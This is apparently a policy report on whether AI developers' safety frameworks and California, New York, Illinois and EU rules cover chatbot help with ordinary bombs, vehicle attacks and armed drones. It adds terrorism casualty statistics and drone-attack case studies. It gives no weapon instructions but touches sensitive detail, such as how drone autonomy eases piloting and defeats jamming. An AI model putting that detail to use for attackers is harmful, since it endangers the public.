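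The policy job emphasizes sophisticated weapons. Anthropic mentions guidance software and models that operate weapons systems, and asks for experience in places such as military research laboratories or weapons manufacturers. The job suits threats from armed drones quite well, but it less obviously covers homemade bombs, which the explosives specialist may handle instead. Neither job description mentions vehicle attacks. These involve no weapons development, so they would more naturally belong to whoever handles violent extremism.

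Anthropic's use of "own" also differs from this report's use of "owner". The policy manager maintains the rules, helps engineers build safeguards and advises on urgent cases, but the job advertisement gives the manager no right to delay a release. In practice, a strong objection from the manager might well hold up a launch. Anthropic's leaders could still overrule it without breaking any commitment in the advertisement.

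Anthropic's job advertisement is evidence of what the company intends to do, and it shows that Anthropic considers explosives worth expert attention. It doesn't show that anyone has taken the job, finished the tests or persuaded the company to act on the results. OpenAI's comparable recruitment appears narrower. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, and mentioned no similar post for explosives. OpenAI may already have explosives expertise or may use outside specialists, so its recruitment alone doesn't show how much work it does on bombs.

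### What the missing threshold changes

An explosives specialist might test a new model a week before launch and find that it would be a much better tutor for a beginner than the previous one. The specialist can ask for stronger filters, and the company may decide to wait for them. But no threshold requires the test, and the company has not published which results would be bad enough to stop the launch. If the company launches anyway, outsiders may never learn about the test.

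The case would be different if the specialist had found the same improvement in help with a known chemical weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High level. Under its governance framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level until it has added enough protection. A threshold therefore forces the company to make a decision, but doesn't guarantee a safe one, because OpenAI still has to judge what counts as adequate.

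A reasonable reply is that the threshold would mostly trigger safeguards that already cover explosives. OpenAI lists filters, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools it uses against risks covered by its governance framework. If the same tools already work against bomb-makers, adding explosives to the framework might add paperwork but little safety. This is a fair point about a model that gives poor help with explosives, but it is weaker for one that gives expert help, because the company can't know how strong its filters need to be unless it has measured how much the model could help without them.

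Refusal rates don't measure how much help a model gives when it does answer. Developers publish reports called system cards for many of their new models, and these commonly include tests of whether the model refuses requests that break the rules. Suppose two models each refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with a bomb. On the hundredth, one gives advice no better than an encyclopaedia entry, and the other works out why a beginner's device isn't functioning. Both models get the same refusal score, but the second is far more dangerous.

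The missing evidence is therefore a capability test, in which experts assess the model's help itself. No major developer appears to have published a test of how much its model would improve a beginner's chances of carrying out a bombing, which fits Hersman and Nelson's complaint about the lack of detail on improvised explosives. Anthropic's job descriptions suggest that it at least plans to run such tests. It may have good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but it could still publish the overall result, as developers do for biological weapons.

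### Government testers

Government laboratories could test whether AI models help people make bombs if the companies don't. The two best known were set up to work with developers under voluntary agreements, and both focus on much the same risks as the companies. The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It didn't mention explosives, but the wording doesn't exclude them.

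Britain's AI Security Institute took its present name in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism. It didn't name bombings among its priorities, but the team could presumably study bomb-making within its existing remit, because bombing is both a crime and a security threat.

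The stated remit of one American taskforce came closer to covering conventional attacks. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought together several government departments and agencies. Its subjects included critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities" as well as CBRN and cybersecurity. Conventional military capabilities would include an armed drone but might not include a truck bomb built by a civilian, because the phrase suggests the weapons of armies.

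TRAINS does not appear to have published any test of a model's help with explosives or other conventional weapons. Even if it still meets, outsiders can't tell whether it has ever used this part of its remit. Some of its work may well be classified. Secret tests could help a developer fix a model before release, but they would do little to help outsiders compare the model's help with a bomb and its help with a nerve agent.

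Governments can also influence what the companies look for. OpenAI says that when it assesses which capabilities could cause severe harm, it considers feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies where appropriate. An official with evidence that chatbots were helping bombers could ask for a new category this way, but OpenAI would still decide whether to add one.

### Sixty deaths under the new AI laws

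Legislators in three American states have written their own definitions of catastrophic AI risk, and the European Union has its own rules. A hypothetical example helps show how these affect conventional attacks. A man asks a chatbot for help designing an ordinary bomb, builds it himself and kills 60 people. The bomb contains no toxic, biological or radioactive material, and the man makes every decision about the attack.

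California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The chatbot in the example is assumed to be large enough to be covered. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to ..." or to more than $1 billion in damage. In either case, the harm must come from a single incident.

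The bombing passes that part because its 60 deaths exceed 50 and happened in one incident. If the design was important to the attack, the model also made a material contribution. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a bomb that killed five people and badly hurt 46 would also pass. OpenAI's governance framework uses a similar figure but counts only deaths, so the second bomb would fall short of it.

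But the harm must also involve the model doing one of three things, and none of them fits the bombing:

- **Helping with a CBRN weapon.** The law covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. An ordinary bomb is none of these.
- **Acting without supervision.** The model must carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the example, a man asked for the design and then chose to use it.
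- **Escaping control.** The model must be "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A chatbot that answers its user's questions isn't doing this, even if the answers break the developer's rules.

A lawyer for the victims might try to use the second item, but that reading seems strained. The argument would be that someone who knowingly helps a murderer can be guilty of murder, so a human who had designed the bomb might be guilty too, and that no employee of the company supervised the chatbot's answers. However, the man himself was directing the model, and the legislature dealt with assistance separately in the item on CBRN weapons. That item would add much less if any help with a killing counted as autonomous murder. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

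The legislature also excluded risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source isn't itself a general-purpose AI model. This resembles a test of marginal risk, and it applies to chemical weapons as well. Even if legislators added explosives to the list, a company could still argue that its chatbot had only repeated what was in old manuals. That argument would be harder to make if the chatbot had corrected a user's particular mistakes, since no manual does that. The law doesn't specify how similar the public information must be.

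The legislators probably chose these dangers deliberately. Their findings give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as examples of their concerns but don't mention bombs. If the man had used expert-level help from the same chatbot to kill the same 60 people with a chemical weapon, the attack would meet the definition unless the public-information exclusion applied.

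New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same three items and the same exclusion for public information. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the original version of the state's RAISE Act used a different term but also depended on CBRN weapons or autonomous conduct. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

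The Illinois governor signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its engrossed text repeats the same definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the act is the first US state AI law to require independent auditors. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. An auditor would check how a company handles the catastrophic risks defined in the act, so a company could pass every audit without testing its model on explosives.

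Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their best models in all of them. If so, that national standard omits explosives, and Congress has not voted on the omission.

### What the state laws leave out as a result

The definition affects many other parts of these laws. In California, a large developer must publish a framework, set thresholds for catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, but it has no such duty for bombs. The state also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban wouldn't cover a false claim that a chatbot can't help bomb-makers, although ordinary consumer protection law might.

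California's new whistleblower protections are limited in a similar way. They cover certain employees who report a serious danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or that the company has broken the law. An employee who warned the attorney general that a model was helping bombers might therefore need to rely on another legal protection.

The state laws would not require the developer to report this bombing. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but the bombing doesn't result from one as the states define it. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 72 hours to report one in New York or Illinois.

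All three states also require a faster warning, within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty doesn't cover a user's plan for an ordinary bombing, because such a plan is not a critical safety incident. Even a plan for a chemical attack might not count before anyone has been hurt, since the relevant part of the definition requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It is therefore largely up to the company whether to call the police about a plot.

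OpenAI's own incident plan also covers incidents that the company has no legal duty to report. Staff can open an investigation after an automated alert, a user complaint or a press report, and they then consider whether to voluntarily contact anyone outside the company. The 60 deaths would surely start this process once OpenAI learned of its chatbot's role. OpenAI could then tell the authorities everything it knew, but the state laws described here would not require it to.

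### A possible opening in Europe

European rules are less closely tied to a list. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as the company's public summary for the Code, uses the same four categories.

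Signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A company could conclude that help with bombings is one of them, and the Code would then require it to analyse the danger before release. But under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. A company therefore has grounds for excluding bombings if older or smaller chatbots can give much the same help, or if each bombing still depends on one person's work.

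European rules are more likely to apply to the bombing after it has happened. The AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, including those in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. The weapon need not be chemical or biological. The word "indirectly" also makes it difficult for a company to argue that the bomber, rather than its chatbot, caused the deaths. Under the Code, a signatory has ten days to report a death once it learns that its model was involved.

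| Rules | In effect | Must the developer assess help with ordinary bombs before release? | Must it report the 60 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | No | No |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Only if it identifies this as a systemic risk | Probably |

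## Deaths from bombs, vehicles and CBRN weapons compared

Researchers know of 546 deaths from the effects of CBRN weapons in attacks by non-state groups between 1990 and 2024. A single truck bomb in Mogadishu, Somalia, killed about as many people in October 2017. Past deaths are a good reason to take explosives seriously, but they are much less useful for judging the risk from a weapon nobody has used yet, such as a virus engineered to cause a pandemic.

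### What the databases count

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which lists attacks worldwide from 1970 but has a gap for 1993. Its definition of terrorism is broad. Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* that it includes the massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which another large database leaves out. By 2007 the Global Terrorism Database held more than 98,000 attacks, about 38,000 of them deadly. Between 1970 and 2018 it recorded only 390 CBRN attacks, which killed 930 people.

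One attack can distort a region's casualty figures, especially for injuries. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* found 779 attacks in the database it used, with 1,123 people killed and 9,061 wounded. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for about 60% of the wounded but only around 1% of the dead. Explosives were the most common weapon, used in about 40% of attacks.

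The latest worldwide totals come from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, which counts 158,987 deaths from 2007, when the commercial database it uses begins, to the end of 2025. The 2025 total of 5,582 was the lowest in the series.

Those totals combine all weapons, and many of the victims died in raids by gunmen rather than in bombings. The Institute describes the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025, which killed 1,284 people. Most were armed assaults on villages or military camps in Africa. The Institute mentions a bomb in only one description, of a suicide car bombing that opened an infantry attack in Somalia, and never mentions a CBRN weapon or a vehicle driven into a crowd. The total of 5,582 deaths therefore overstates the toll of conventional attacks in this report's sense.

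START has a separate database for CBRN weapons. An earlier version, the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, held 517 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2016, including plots that never became attacks. START built it because most older datasets were compiled as if every source were equally reliable, with little checking that the events had happened.

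*Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes the updated version, which has 593 events up to June 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 65 are known to have killed someone through the CBRN agent itself. More than four in five attacks used chemicals. Another 28 used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, which can't spread from person to person.

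The 546 deaths are a minimum, because public information on 28 attacks is too limited to show how many people the agent killed. An earlier tally of total deaths in the database up to 2020 was higher, at 980, perhaps because it included people killed by bombs or guns in the same attacks. The database relies on public sources, so it probably misses more events in countries with secretive courts and weak news media than in the United States.

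It also leaves out attacks by governments and most purely criminal attacks. The criminal cases matter here because a chatbot's help with a poisoning is just as dangerous when the motive is money or revenge. Binder reports that 12 people acting alone for criminal reasons each killed at least five victims with CBRN agents, and together killed 203. Only one of the 12 was known to have an advanced education. START has begun a separate database of criminal events, but it has only 71 so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, which killed at least 64 people.

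The 284 CBRN attacks and attempts killed just under two people each on average, as did the 2,944 terrorist attacks of all kinds in the Global Terrorism Index for 2025. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it suggests that CBRN weapons have killed so few people mainly because attackers have rarely used them.

### Casualties by weapon

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives a useful breakdown by weapon, although it is old and counts deaths and injuries together. It uses the RAND-MIPT database, which the RAND Corporation began and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism continued. The paper covers attacks from 1968 to June 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average number of people killed or injured per attack gives the approximate totals in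 the table.

| Weapon | Attacks | Average killed or injured | Approximate total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 92,200 | 72% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 18,800 | 15% |
| Other or unknown, including September 11 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 9,300 | 7% |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274.1 | 5,200 | 4% |
| Fire | 133 | 16.8 | 2,200 | 2% |
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 600 | 0.5% |

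Explosives account for almost three-quarters of the casualties. Chemical and biological weapons have by far the highest average per attack, but 5,012 of their roughly 5,200 casualties come from the Tokyo attack, and Clauset and colleagues consider that figure erroneously high. The other 18 chemical and biological attacks killed or injured an average of about 11 people, fewer than the average attack with explosives.

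The table has no row for driving vehicles into crowds, which was a minor method before 2006. Any cases in the data are presumably counted under "other".

A ranking by deaths alone would look somewhat different. Bombs tend to wound many more people than they kill, while *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* found that attackers with knives and similar weapons killed 2.45 people for every one they wounded. Explosives would probably still rank far above knives, since most knife attacks have only one or two victims.

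### The deadliest attacks

The table lists some of the worst bombings and vehicle attacks alongside the best-known chemical and biological ones. The death tolls exclude attackers.

| Attack | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mogadishu, 2017 | Truck bomb | More than 500, with some counts reaching 587 |
| Sinjar area, Iraq, 2007 | Coordinated truck bombs | About 500 |
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | Bomb on an airliner | 329 |
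| Bali, 2002 | Bombs in a nightlife district | 202 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 |
| Nice, 2016 | Truck driven into a crowd | 86 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | Pickup truck driven into a crowd | 14 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 12 to 14 in most counts |
| United States, 2001 | Anthrax sent by post | 5 |

The bombings in the table and the truck attack in Nice all pass the bar of 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. The New Orleans, Tokyo and anthrax attacks fall well short, even though OpenAI has a threshold for the weapons used in the last two.

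Sources differ on the Tokyo death toll partly because some victims died long afterwards. Early counts gave 12 deaths, and many later ones give 13. The total reached 14 in 2020, when a woman who had been severely disabled since the attack died. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, gives 19, well above the usual range. The number of injured is even less certain. The East Asian study gives 5,500, but the total depends on who counts as injured, because thousands of people went to hospital that day and many had mild symptoms or none.

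The RAND-MIPT database lists 5,213 casualties for the 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Nairobi and 5,012 for the Tokyo sarin attack. But the bomb killed more than 200 people, over 14 times as many as the sarin did. It is unclear whether either attack reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the database totals don't separate grave injuries from minor ones.

### September 11

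The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without any CBRN weapon. The hijackers flew airliners into buildings, so the attacks are hard to group with either truck bombs or vans driven into crowds. Clauset and colleagues class the attacks as unconventional.

The September 11 attacks would also distort any average. The attack on New York alone accounts for about 7% of all deaths in the data, which include 9,101 deadly attacks. If September 11 counted as a vehicle attack, vehicles would look far more lethal than they usually are. Leaving it out of every category would hide that terrorists can kill thousands by conventional means.

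The September 11 attacks show that an attack can kill thousands of people without a CBRN weapon, so OpenAI's severity criterion doesn't rule out every attack by ordinary means. In October 2023, Hamas, a large armed organisation, killed 1,150 people in a coordinated assault on Israel, by the Institute for Economics & Peace's count. That is closer to the scale of September 11 than any bombing in the table. Neither attack resembles what one person could do with a rented truck and help from a chatbot.

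### Why a few attacks account for so many deaths

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, but a small number kill hundreds. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, showed in 2005 that the sizes of attacks follow a fairly regular pattern called a power law. Above a minimum size *m*, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is:

(x/m)^−(a−1)

The number *a* determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. If *a* is small, very large attacks are less unusual, and statisticians say that the distribution has a "heavy tail". For the RAND-MIPT data from 1968 to 2007, Clauset and Woodard estimate that *a* is 2.4, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and that the pattern starts at ten deaths. This gives an exponent of −1.4:

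- **At least 100 deaths:** (100/10)^−1.4 is about 0.04, or 1 in 25.
- **At least 1,000 deaths:** (1,000/10)^−1.4 is about 0.0016, or 1 in 630.

These odds apply only to attacks that kill at least ten people, which made up about 7.5% of the deadly attacks in the data.

Under this formula, attacks that kill at least twice as many people are about 2.6 times rarer, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. If instead every *additional ten deaths* made an attack 2.6 times rarer, only about 1 in 6,200 attacks that killed at least ten people would kill at least 100, and a bombing like Oklahoma City would be almost unheard of.

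A heavy tail also makes averages misleading. If the pattern held at every size above ten deaths, half of these attacks would kill 16 people or fewer, but the average would be 35. The 4% of attacks that killed at least 100 people would account for about 40% of the deaths, so a safety team that planned only for the typical attack would miss much of the harm.

Clauset and Woodard tested whether September 11 was a statistical outlier. They removed it from the data, fitted several curves to the remaining attacks and estimated an 11% to 35% chance, depending on the curve, of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. This suggests that such an attack was unlikely, but not an outlier. Clauset and Woodard got a broadly similar result using only data from before 1998, which included no terrorist attack with thousands of deaths.

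The range is wide because two other curves fit the data about as well as the power law, and very large attacks are rarer under both. The result also depends on the database. In the Global Terrorism Database, the best estimate of *a* is 2.91, for attacks with at least 39 deaths, and the fit is worse. Under that estimate, about 1 in 490 attacks that kill at least 39 people would kill at least 1,000, compared with 1 in 94 if *a* is 2.4. The figure of 1 in 630 is therefore a rough guide.

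They also estimated the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 for each type of weapon. Over the whole period, it was 37% for explosives and 2% for chemical and biological weapons. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 17–77% and 0–9%, but they don't overlap. Chemical and biological attacks had the heavier tail, so each one was more likely to become a catastrophe, but there were so few of them that explosives still posed the greater risk overall.

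### The case for following the death toll

On this evidence, a company that wanted to prevent the attacks most likely to kill people would give explosives at least as much attention as chemical weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument in the Breaking Defense article. He points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and he wants AI companies to consider how likely a threat is as well as how large it could be.

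There is a strong argument against setting a threshold for a small chemical attack but none for a large bombing. Non-state groups have long used chemical weapons, and their deadliest chemical attacks have killed far fewer people than the deadliest bombings. Chemical weapons also can't start an epidemic.

The argument is weaker as a guide to how much harm an AI model could do. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, 98% of terrorism deaths since 2007 occurred in countries involved in a conflict. Many of the killers belonged to armed groups that already had weapons, training and experienced members. In Western countries, terrorists killed 990 people over the same 19 years, or about 52 a year, and lone attackers carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the last five years. If chatbots mainly help inexperienced people who work alone, the Western figure is a better starting point than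 the global one for estimating that harm.

Some attackers also switch between types of weapon. Binder identifies 32 abandoned CBRN plots, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot instead. A couple in Britain planned to use the poison ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State gave up on a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and went back to chemicals before the police stopped it.

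If an AI company blocks help with chemical weapons much more effectively than help with bombs, some users may also switch from chemical weapons to bombs. Whether this makes the public safer depends on the plot. Binder notes that a government might prefer not to push plotters from CBRN weapons towards conventional ones if the CBRN plot was more likely to fail or be discovered. Twelve cases are too few to show how often a particular safeguard would cause a switch, but they are a reason to consider the two kinds of weapon together.

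### What the curve cannot say about a pandemic

If the power law also held for much larger attacks, with *a* at 2.4, about 1 in 10 million attacks that kill at least ten people would kill at least a million. The RAND-MIPT database has about 25 attacks a year with at least ten deaths, so an attack on that scale would happen on average about once every 400,000 years.

This number can't be used to estimate the risk from a pandemic weapon. Nearly all the attacks behind the curve involved explosives or firearms, and no truck bomb can kill a million people, however many attempts there are. A contagious virus does its damage by passing from person to person, so the regular pattern among bombings and shootings can't be used to predict how well a terrorist's virus would spread.

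Using only the chemical and biological attacks doesn't solve the problem. For those, Clauset and colleagues estimate that *a* is 1.5, counting injuries as well as deaths and starting from a single casualty. Extending that curve gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack harms at least a million people. But the estimate of *a* is based on 19 attacks and has a standard error of 0.2. The chance is about 1 in 63 if *a* is 1.3 and about 1 in 16,000 if it is 1.7. The 19 attacks include Tokyo, where the casualty figure is disputed, and none of them started an epidemic.

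Statisticians have debated how far even the ordinary forecasts can be trusted. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, reply that the regularity of the pattern suggests smaller attacks can help predict larger ones. That seems reasonable for extrapolating from a bombing with 100 deaths to one with 300, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from bombs to pathogens.

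Their method also assumes that the process behind terrorist attacks stays roughly the same over time. In the original paper, Clauset and Woodard write that this assumption is unlikely to hold in the long term, and they list technology among the things that change. An AI model that made biological weapons much easier to build would be such a change.

### Why the absence of a pandemic attack is weak evidence

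No terrorist has ever caused a pandemic, but that is only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the chance of such an attack had been 1% in every year from 1990 to 2024, there would still have been about a 70% chance of seeing none in those 35 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, 35 years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 8%.

If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, it would add an average of 10,000 deaths a year. That is more than the average of about 8,400 terrorism deaths a year in the Global Terrorism Index since 2007. The 1% is an invented figure, but the historical record can't show that it is too high.

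The problem is worse if the risk has changed recently. People have had easy access to capable chatbots only since late 2022, so the relevant period is about four years. If chatbots had raised the yearly chance of a pandemic attack to 10%, there would still be a 66% chance of no attack in four years. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 10% and 0.1% were equally likely should still give the 10% figure a probability of about 40% after four years without an attack.

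Bombings are so common that a large increase would probably show up in the data within a few years, and a company could then tighten its safeguards. By the time a pandemic weapon appeared in the data, it might already have killed more people than all the bombings on record. This is a good reason to test models for biological risks before release, even though the historical toll of biological attacks is tiny.

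But the historical record can't rule out many imaginary weapons either, so a company still needs some positive reason to think a threat is realistic. Something other than luck may also explain why terrorists have killed few people with CBRN weapons. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that attempts to obtain or use sophisticated biological agents are extremely rare. Better AI models could remove part of the obstacle if it is mainly a lack of skill, but they would make less difference if most terrorists don't want to start an epidemic that could kill their own supporters.

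Failed and abandoned plots could help distinguish between these explanations, because they show who tried and what stopped them. Binder thinks they may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. So far, START's database shows no surge in CBRN events. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017, and every recorded attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. But news of plots often emerges late, and START's data collection ended in June 2024, so the database can't show the effect of any model released since then.

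## Drones and sabotage of infrastructure

Past death tolls are a poor guide to the risk from armed drones and sabotage, as they are for pandemics, but for different reasons. Armed groups' drones have improved so quickly that figures from five years ago reflect a much weaker weapon. Sabotage of a power supply seldom kills anyone immediately. Victims tend to die at home or in care over the next few days, so lists of attacks and their death tolls mostly miss them.

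### From hobby drones to 20 strikes a day

The jihadist group Islamic State was the first non-state group to use armed drones regularly. In Iraq and Syria, it mostly flew small, hobbyist-style quadcopters and dropped small explosives from them. In October 2016, a drone blew up after Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq had recovered it, killing two of them. Drones caused only a small share of the thousands of deaths in the battle for Mosul, which began the same month.

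Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*, counts seven drone attacks from 2019 to 2023 by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that controlled part of north-western Syria. During the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, the group's drone unit was carrying out as many as 20 strikes a day. A forecast based on its record up to 2023 would have been one or two a year.

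HTS had spent about ten years preparing. It had a substantial budget, dispersed workshops, an engineer in charge and what seems to have been a training academy. It copied captured Russian and Iranian aircraft, imported components and 3D-printed some parts. Some of its longer-range drones could carry up to 100 kilograms of explosives, far more than a hobby quadcopter can lift. Dass thinks control of territory made much of this possible, because it gave the group a safe place to experiment and bring in supplies.

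### Three attacks with disputed tolls

The attack on the Homs military academy in Syria on 5 October 2023 may be the deadliest drone attack by a non-state group, but the death toll and the attacker's identity are disputed. At least two explosions hit a graduation ceremony attended by about 2,000 civilians, mostly relatives of the cadets. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) verified 63 deaths, including 37 civilians. Middle East Eye (2023) reported counts of 89 from the Syrian health ministry and at least 123 from the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain. Syria in Transition's *Death from above?* (2023) gives 129.

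No group claimed the attack. The government first blamed unnamed armed groups with foreign backing and later a jihadist group based in Idlib, in the north-west. Dass writes that HTS was widely understood to be responsible. The UN investigators found that most accounts pointed to armed drones, but according to Syria in Transition, even some government supporters doubted that drones were involved. The case is therefore good evidence of how many people such an attack might kill, but weaker evidence of what a particular group could do.

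The other two attacks took place in Sudan, where the army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 19 September 2025, a drone hit a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher during dawn prayers. Khaled and Hatem (2025) reported at least 70 deaths and said that local aid groups and the army blamed the RSF. Darfur24 described the RSF's responsibility as alleged and reported that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 75 or more.

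On 4 December 2025, drones struck a kindergarten in the town of Kalogi and then the hospital treating the injured. UN News' *Sudan* (2025) reports a World Health Organization count of 114 dead, including 63 children. OHCHR's *Sudan* (2025), released by the UN human rights office eight days later, reports at least 89 civilians killed, including 43 children. RTÉ's *Drone strikes on Sudan kindergarten, hospital kill dozens* reports that a local official blamed the RSF. The UN's human rights chief did not say who was responsible for that month's strikes in the region.

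Every death count puts each of these attacks above 50 deaths, the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. The highest counts for Homs and Kalogi also exceed the 86 deaths in the Nice truck attack. The weapons ranking by Clauset and colleagues, which uses data only up to 2006, does not include drones.

The wider figures for Sudan have risen just as fast. The conflict monitor ACLED counted at least 2,670 people killed by drones there in 2025, according to NDTV's *Over 1,000 civilians died in Sudan drone strikes* (2026). Deaths rose 600% from 2024 while attacks rose 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. Drones caused roughly 1,100 of the about 1,400 civilian deaths that the UN documented in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Drone strikes killed 1,100 civilians in Sudan through June, U.N. says*.

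### Who supplied the aircraft

Very little of this shows what a small group could do with a chatbot. Sudan's totals include strikes by a national army. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* reports at least 152 civilian deaths in one state in early March 2026 from attacks attributed to the Sudanese Armed Forces. In June 2026, a British minister said both sides were using weapons from external backers, according to The North Africa Post. Fighters who receive finished drones and training from a foreign government have little need for a chatbot's help to build them.

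The same doubt applies to newer rebel drone forces. On 29 November 2026, a drone hit an Ethiopian army base in Bahir Dar, and the rebel movement Fano claimed the attack. Mereja Media's *Bahir Dar drone strike* (2026) reports that ACLED confirmed the strike but not the damage. Ethiopia's government has repeatedly accused Eritrea of arming the rebels. If that is true, this attack, too, is better evidence of what state suppliers provide than of what rebels can build alone.

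HTS is the more worrying case because it made many of its own drones. AI help could plausibly shorten a ten-year engineering effort like that one. But a chatbot cannot supply the land, money and hundreds of chances to learn from failure that the group also had.

Small cells have a much shorter record of drone attacks. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president was speaking. They injured several soldiers but killed nobody. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Nashville and accused him of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation. His supposed accomplices included undercover FBI staff. No cell without territory or a state supplier appears to have killed dozens of people with drones, though until recently the same was true of armed groups in general.

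### What autonomy changes

A pilot who flies an attack drone by hand usually steers by live video from its camera. That takes practice, and HTS trained its pilots with video games and mock targets. Software that keeps the aircraft steady and guides it towards an object the user has selected reduces the skill needed. A small cell would also need fewer practice flights, which neighbours or the police might notice.

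Hand-flown drones often depend on a radio link, which defenders can jam. Jamming the link at the end of the flight is less effective if the drone can finish without instructions. This autonomy probably helps an attacker most at a well-protected site, because most crowded places have no jammers.

Autonomy can also let one person direct more drones. An attack with ten hand-flown drones normally needs ten pilots, so the organiser has to recruit and trust nine other people. If one person could direct all ten, the plot would involve fewer people who might talk or turn out to be informants. This matters more in Western countries, where lone attackers carry out most fatal attacks, than in Sudan, where both sides have plenty of fighters.

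The attacker would still need ten aircraft and ten explosive charges. A small quadcopter carries a tiny fraction of a truck bomb's load, so ten of them may do less damage than one truck. Unless the attacker can buy or steal military munitions, they also have to make the explosives. A developer that tested only whether its model helps with the aircraft could therefore miss help with the explosives, which are the harder part.

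Unlike the software on board a drone, a language model usually doesn't fly the aircraft, but it can write code, explain a manual or find the cause of a fault. There is almost no published evidence on how much this helps beginners with armed drones, and no major developer appears to have released a test of it.

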